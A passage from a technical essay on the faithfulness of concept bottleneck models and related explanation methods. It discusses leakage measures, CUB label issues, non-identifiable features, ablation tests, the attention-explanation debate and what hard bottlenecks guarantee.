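The standard fix is to give the head only yes-or-no answers. If the cat-and-dog model rounds its probabilities, cats and dogs both become "yes", and the head can do no better than chance at separating them. If the model instead averages over the possible answers, as the hard models in the earlier section do, its output can differ by at most 0.03 between cats and dogs.

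Small differences can still add up over many concepts. If 112 independent concepts each had a probability of 0.61 for cats and 0.64 for dogs, one randomly drawn list of answers would be enough to tell a cat from a dog about 63% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues likewise found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

A larger drawback is lower accuracy, which depends on how well the concepts describe the classes. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six concept bottleneck models on several datasets, including PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes.

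| Classifier | Correct class on PartImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77% |
| Soft bottleneck models | 71–75% |
| Classifier given the true concepts | about 12% |
| Hard bottleneck models | 9–10% |

The soft models predicted 98 or 99% of the individual concepts correctly, so a user who checked these predictions would find hardly any mistakes. Yet a model using only the true concepts could reach an accuracy of only about 12%. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore come from information that the yes-or-no concepts do not contain.

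Alshami and colleagues measured leakage by comparing each predicted concept ĉ with its true value c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the class. Hard models scored close to zero on all three datasets, while soft models scored higher, especially where the concepts covered the classes poorly. Because the formula evaluates each concept separately, it can miss information encoded across several concepts, such as the 112 weak signals above.

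*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage in groups of concepts, starting with those least related to the class and adding the others step by step. It calculates how much better the learned values predict the class than the true values do. In one of the paper's examples, a network stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on which classifier they used to calculate it.

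Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy without leakage by adding a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no features that the network learns for itself. The user can include these features or have the model predict without them. The side channel keeps the missing information out of the named concepts and lets developers estimate how much the model depends on it, but it doesn't explain that information.

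*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a defect. Real concept sets are usually incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when users correct its concepts, and proposes a training objective that encourages benign leakage.

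This is a good argument for using some leaky models, but it does not support the second premise. If the benign part of a concept's value decides the class, an explanation that shows only the concept's name and probability leaves out what decided the class. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts. That seems too strong for hard models, because their predictions, though possibly poor, follow from the concepts alone.

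### Concepts predicted from the wrong evidence

Hard concepts barely reduce accuracy on CUB's bird photographs. Alshami and colleagues report accuracies of 72 to 73% for hard models, 70 to 74% for soft ones and 73% for an ordinary network. But CUB's labels make this result less reassuring, and much research depends on them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used CUB.

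CUB's usual labels are assigned by species, not by individual photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agreed in about 82% of cases. A detector that reported what the annotators saw would score about 82% against the usual labels. The networks in the study scored about 95%, which they could hardly have done without using the species to infer the labels.

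The species accuracy supports the same conclusion. Classifiers that received the true annotations of each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly, while the concept bottleneck model identified 72.6%. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and because a network can detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label records. But the gap is too large to attribute to the concepts without further tests.

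Saralajew and colleagues next restricted a network so that it calculated each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. A simple classifier's accuracy in identifying the species from these scores fell from 72% to 43%. The restriction also let the researchers see which patch had produced each score. For concepts about the head, the strongest patch was near the head in 80% of cases. For concepts about the body, it was near the body in only 18%, and the network often used the head instead. When they trained the network on the annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

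A "black belly" inferred from the head can still have an accurate probability, because birds with that head usually have black bellies. However, a user would assume the probability was based on the belly. This matters when a familiar head appears on an unfamiliar body. Alshami and colleagues tested this with synthetic images that swap one attribute of a bird for another. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases.

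Exchanging detectors between networks would not expose this problem. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did so on CUB, accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and they concluded that concept detection there was mostly reliable. The small drop is evidence against private codes, but detectors would also be interchangeable if every network made the same mistake of inferring the belly from the head.

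### Features without fixed axes

Concept labels at least give each feature an intended meaning. Without them, the mathematics may leave open which features a model has. Suppose a model describes each review by two latent features, z_1 and z_2, whose values follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

p(z_1, z_2) = (1 / 2π) × exp(−(z_1² + z_2²) / 2)

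It depends only on the distance from the origin, so the distribution looks the same from every direction. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, we get two new features:

u = (z_1 + z_2) / √2, v = (z_2 − z_1) / √2

The new features u and v are again independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose people would name z_1 "tedium" and z_2 "bad acting", and the score for "negative" is z_1. In terms of the new features, this score is 0.71u − 0.71v. A review with z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 0 has u = 1.41 and v = −1.41, and both formulas give a score of 2.

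With the first pair of features, the explanation is that tedium alone determined the decision, while with the second, it is that two mixtures of tedium and bad acting contributed 1 each. Both versions assign the same probability to every review and every class, and the uncertainty about a review can rotate along with the features. More data of the same kind therefore cannot show which pair is right. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

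Ablation does not distinguish between the two explanations either. Setting z_1 to zero reduces the score from 2 to 0, and setting u to zero reduces it from 2 to 1. Each explanation correctly predicts the effects of removing its own features, so the third premise can hold for both.

Something else has to fix the axes. Concept labels can do so if training gives them enough weight. A different prior can also help. For instance, the Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer forbids negative feature strengths, which would rule out v = −1.41. But even if a constraint picks out one set of axes, people may not find them meaningful.

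### Networks that differ only when something changes

The third premise concerns use, and here the albatross example from the discussion of fitted models can be made exact. Suppose every photograph in a dataset shows both an ocean and long wings or neither. A network detects both features perfectly, giving each a value of 1 or 0, and calculates the log odds of "albatross" in one of four ways:

- **Ocean only:** −2 + 4 × ocean
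- **Wings only:** −2 + 4 × wings
- **Sum of both:** −2 + 2 × ocean + 2 × wings
- **Either one:** −2 + 4 × the larger of the two values

All four networks give "albatross" a probability of 0.88 when both features are present and 0.12 when neither is. They therefore have the same posterior support, weights of evidence and fitted probability tables, however many photographs of this kind someone collects. The networks differ only when an ablation sets a feature to zero.

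| Network | Nothing removed | Ocean removed | Wings removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Wings only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sum of both | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Either one | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A photograph of an albatross on a lawn would have the same effect as removing the ocean.

The last row shows that removing features one at a time can also mislead. Neither removal has any effect, so a user might conclude that the network uses neither the ocean nor the wings, when either is enough for the prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that finds the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when everything else is erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes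 it. For the "either one" network, keeping either "ocean" or "wings" would preserve the prediction, and changing it would require erasing both.

In one example from Canizales and colleagues, keeping "harbour" was enough for an image classifier to recognise certain ships, which suggests that it relied on the surroundings. However, they note that their procedures for erasing concepts may also change the strength of concepts they mean to keep. An edit can also produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network's response to those may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

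### The attention debate

Researchers asked a similar question in 2019 about attention weights in text classifiers. Because the weights sum to one, a weight of 0.7 on "boring" could look like the word's share of the decision.

Jain and Wallace challenged this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They compared attention weights with other measures of how much each word affected the output, and often found only weak agreement. Keeping the rest of a trained network fixed, they also frequently found very different attention weights for a given text that left the output almost unchanged. In the same year, Serrano and Smith removed the contributions of the most heavily weighted words from the calculation, and often had to remove many before the decision changed.

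Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights for a single text does not show that a trained network would ever produce the replacements. They instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that read each word without its context. The simpler network performed better with the original weights, which is evidence that those weights contained real information about the words. But on some datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

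Espinosa Zarlenga summarises the outcome as strong evidence that attention weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect how a model decides. The weights do enter the computation, since the network multiplies by them. But they are shares assigned to vectors rather than words, and, as with DoLFIn's word shares, the vector for "boring" may already contain information from neighbouring words. A large weight may also not matter if its vector has little effect on the output.

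Other weights produce the same output, so the output alone cannot confirm which weights the network actually has. This does not show that the network ignored its actual weights.

### Explanations that contain the answer

Some methods train a second network, a selector, to pick out the parts of an input that matter. For text, the selector gives the probability that each word belongs in the explanation. A predictor then receives only the selected words. If it reproduces the class, those words appear to be sufficient for the decision.

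But the selector can encode the class in its choice of words, and the predictor can learn to decode it. Suppose the selector has correctly classified "This film would be wonderful, if the beginning wasn't so boring". It could select "This" for every positive review and "film" for every negative one. The predictor could then be right every time just by checking which position is filled, but the words given as the explanation would have nothing to do with the verdict. Jethani and colleagues showed in 2021 that several popular methods allow this kind of encoding.

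In Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, the selection becomes a random variable in a probabilistic model. If z is a list that marks each part of the input as selected or not, the prediction is

p(y | x) = sum over all selections z of p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

Senetaire and colleagues show that several earlier methods are special cases of this model, and identify a common weakness in how those methods fill in the unselected parts of the input. Most use zeros, which lets the predictor detect which parts were selected. Senetaire and colleagues instead fill in the unselected parts with several plausible samples and average the predictions, which makes the selection much harder to detect. They report that the selections became more reasonable on data where the relevant parts were known.

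The formula is valid under probability theory with either kind of filling, so even when the probabilistic model is sound, an explainer that knows the answer can always encode it in the explanation. PACE's faithfulness score is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Predicting the effect of an ablation

A probabilistic explanation that describes the network's computation should be able to predict what happens when someone changes that computation. A suitable test has four steps:

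1. Use the explanation to predict how much each class probability will change if a feature takes a certain value, such as zero.
2. Force the feature to that value inside the network and record the actual change.
3. Compare the predicted and actual changes over many inputs, features and combinations of features.
4. Repeat the procedure on a network of the same design with random weights.

The last step compares the trained network with a random one to check where the explanation comes from. The trained network's explanation should not predict the changes in the random network. If the method finds the same sensible-looking features in both, they probably come from the data or from the method itself. Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for saliency maps in 2018 and found that some maps, including those from Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when they randomised a network's upper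 layers. Alshami and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, among other methods, to measure how much of a concept's evidence lies in the right part of a bird, and it gave higher values (53 to 68%) than ordinary Grad-CAM (26 to 40%).

Many explanations fail at the first step because they make no numerical prediction. In the DoLFIn example with "wonderful" and "boring", the probability of "positive" was 0.41, and removing feature 2 would raise it to 0.73. With tripled feature vectors, the same removal would raise it from 0.26 to 0.95. DoLFIn's counts are identical in both versions, so they can suggest the direction of the change but not its size.

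Emneby and colleagues came close to the full test with their belief edits, because they compared predicted outputs with actual ones. They lacked only the random-weights control, which Abdullah X used to test readouts.

Saralajew and colleagues ran a related test for named concepts, changing the image instead of the network. They blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, such as the wing for "black wings", and measured the effect on the concept's score and on the predicted species. For comparison, they also blurred a random area. They tested two networks. The first was a concept embedding model, which gives the head a list of numbers for each concept but shows the user only a single score. The second was their restricted network with small patches.

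| | Concept embedding model | Restricted network |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the concept score | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Average drop when the right part is blurred | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Average drop when a random area is blurred | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| Predicted species changes when the right part is blurred | 19.4% | 29.1% |

Blurring the relevant part changed the species the embedding model predicted in almost a fifth of cases, but its scores hardly changed. A user who saw only the scores would have had no reason to expect a different species. If the scores described the model's decision, they should have changed when it did.

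A further test indicates that the head was using information that the user could not see. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the embedding model's visible scores. Its accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 75.0% when it was given the complete lists of numbers and 76.9% for the model itself. When they trained the model on annotations of individual photographs, the visible scores gave 52.2%, the complete lists 68.6% and the model itself 67.5%.

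The restricted network's scores changed much more, but often in response to blurring the wrong part. Blurring the head reduced the average score of the head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts reduced the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135. A large change therefore supports the claim that a score depends on a local region of the image, but the explanation also has to identify the right region.

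Photographs limit such tests, because blurring a wing also removes its shape, its texture and perhaps part of the background. Skirzyński and colleagues designed a dataset that avoids this problem. It contains 7,680 synthetic robots, each a known combination of body parts, and the researchers set the rule that determines a robot's class from its parts. They can therefore change one part at a time, produce combinations that never occurred in training, and know what a correct decision would depend on. They designed the dataset to measure how useful concept bottleneck models are, but it would also suit comparing predicted and actual changes.

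### What a hard bottleneck guarantees

Defenders of built-in explanations have a good reply to much of this, because the design guarantees that the concepts determine the prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines the design so that the prediction depends on the input only through the concepts. In a hard bottleneck such as Park's, two photographs with the same distribution over lists of yes-or-no answers must receive the same class probabilities. The third premise is therefore true by construction, and no ablation is needed to show that the class depends on the concepts alone.

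The guarantee also makes some questions answerable by proof. Suppose a linear head's score for "crow" exceeds its score for "robin" by

−1 + 3 × black wings + 1 × long bill − 1 × red breast

If the wings are black, the worst case for "crow" is a short bill and a red breast. The difference is then −1 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 1. This is still positive, so black wings are enough for the head to score "crow" above "robin", whatever the other two concepts are. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to find sets of hidden units that guarantee a class against all its rivals, where removing any unit would break the guarantee. The proof requires every unit's value to lie between 0 and 1 and covers only the final linear layer.

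The guarantee for a hard bottleneck also doesn't cover the step from the image to the concepts, where most of the computation takes place. A hard "black belly" concept can depend on the bird's head just as much as a soft one. Under CUB's usual labels, even a list of yes-or-no concepts can identify the species, so a network could recognise the species first and then fill in the concepts that belong to it. The classification head would still calculate the class from the concepts exactly as the explanation states, but the concepts would result from the network's decision and wouldn't be the reasons for it.

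A correct account of the head also doesn't give an order of reasoning, because a linear head adds up all the contributions at once. People naturally but wrongly read a list of concepts as a series of steps, in which the network noticed black wings, ruled out the robin and then settled on the crow. If the model averages over many possible lists, it doesn't even choose one set of concepts before calculating the class.
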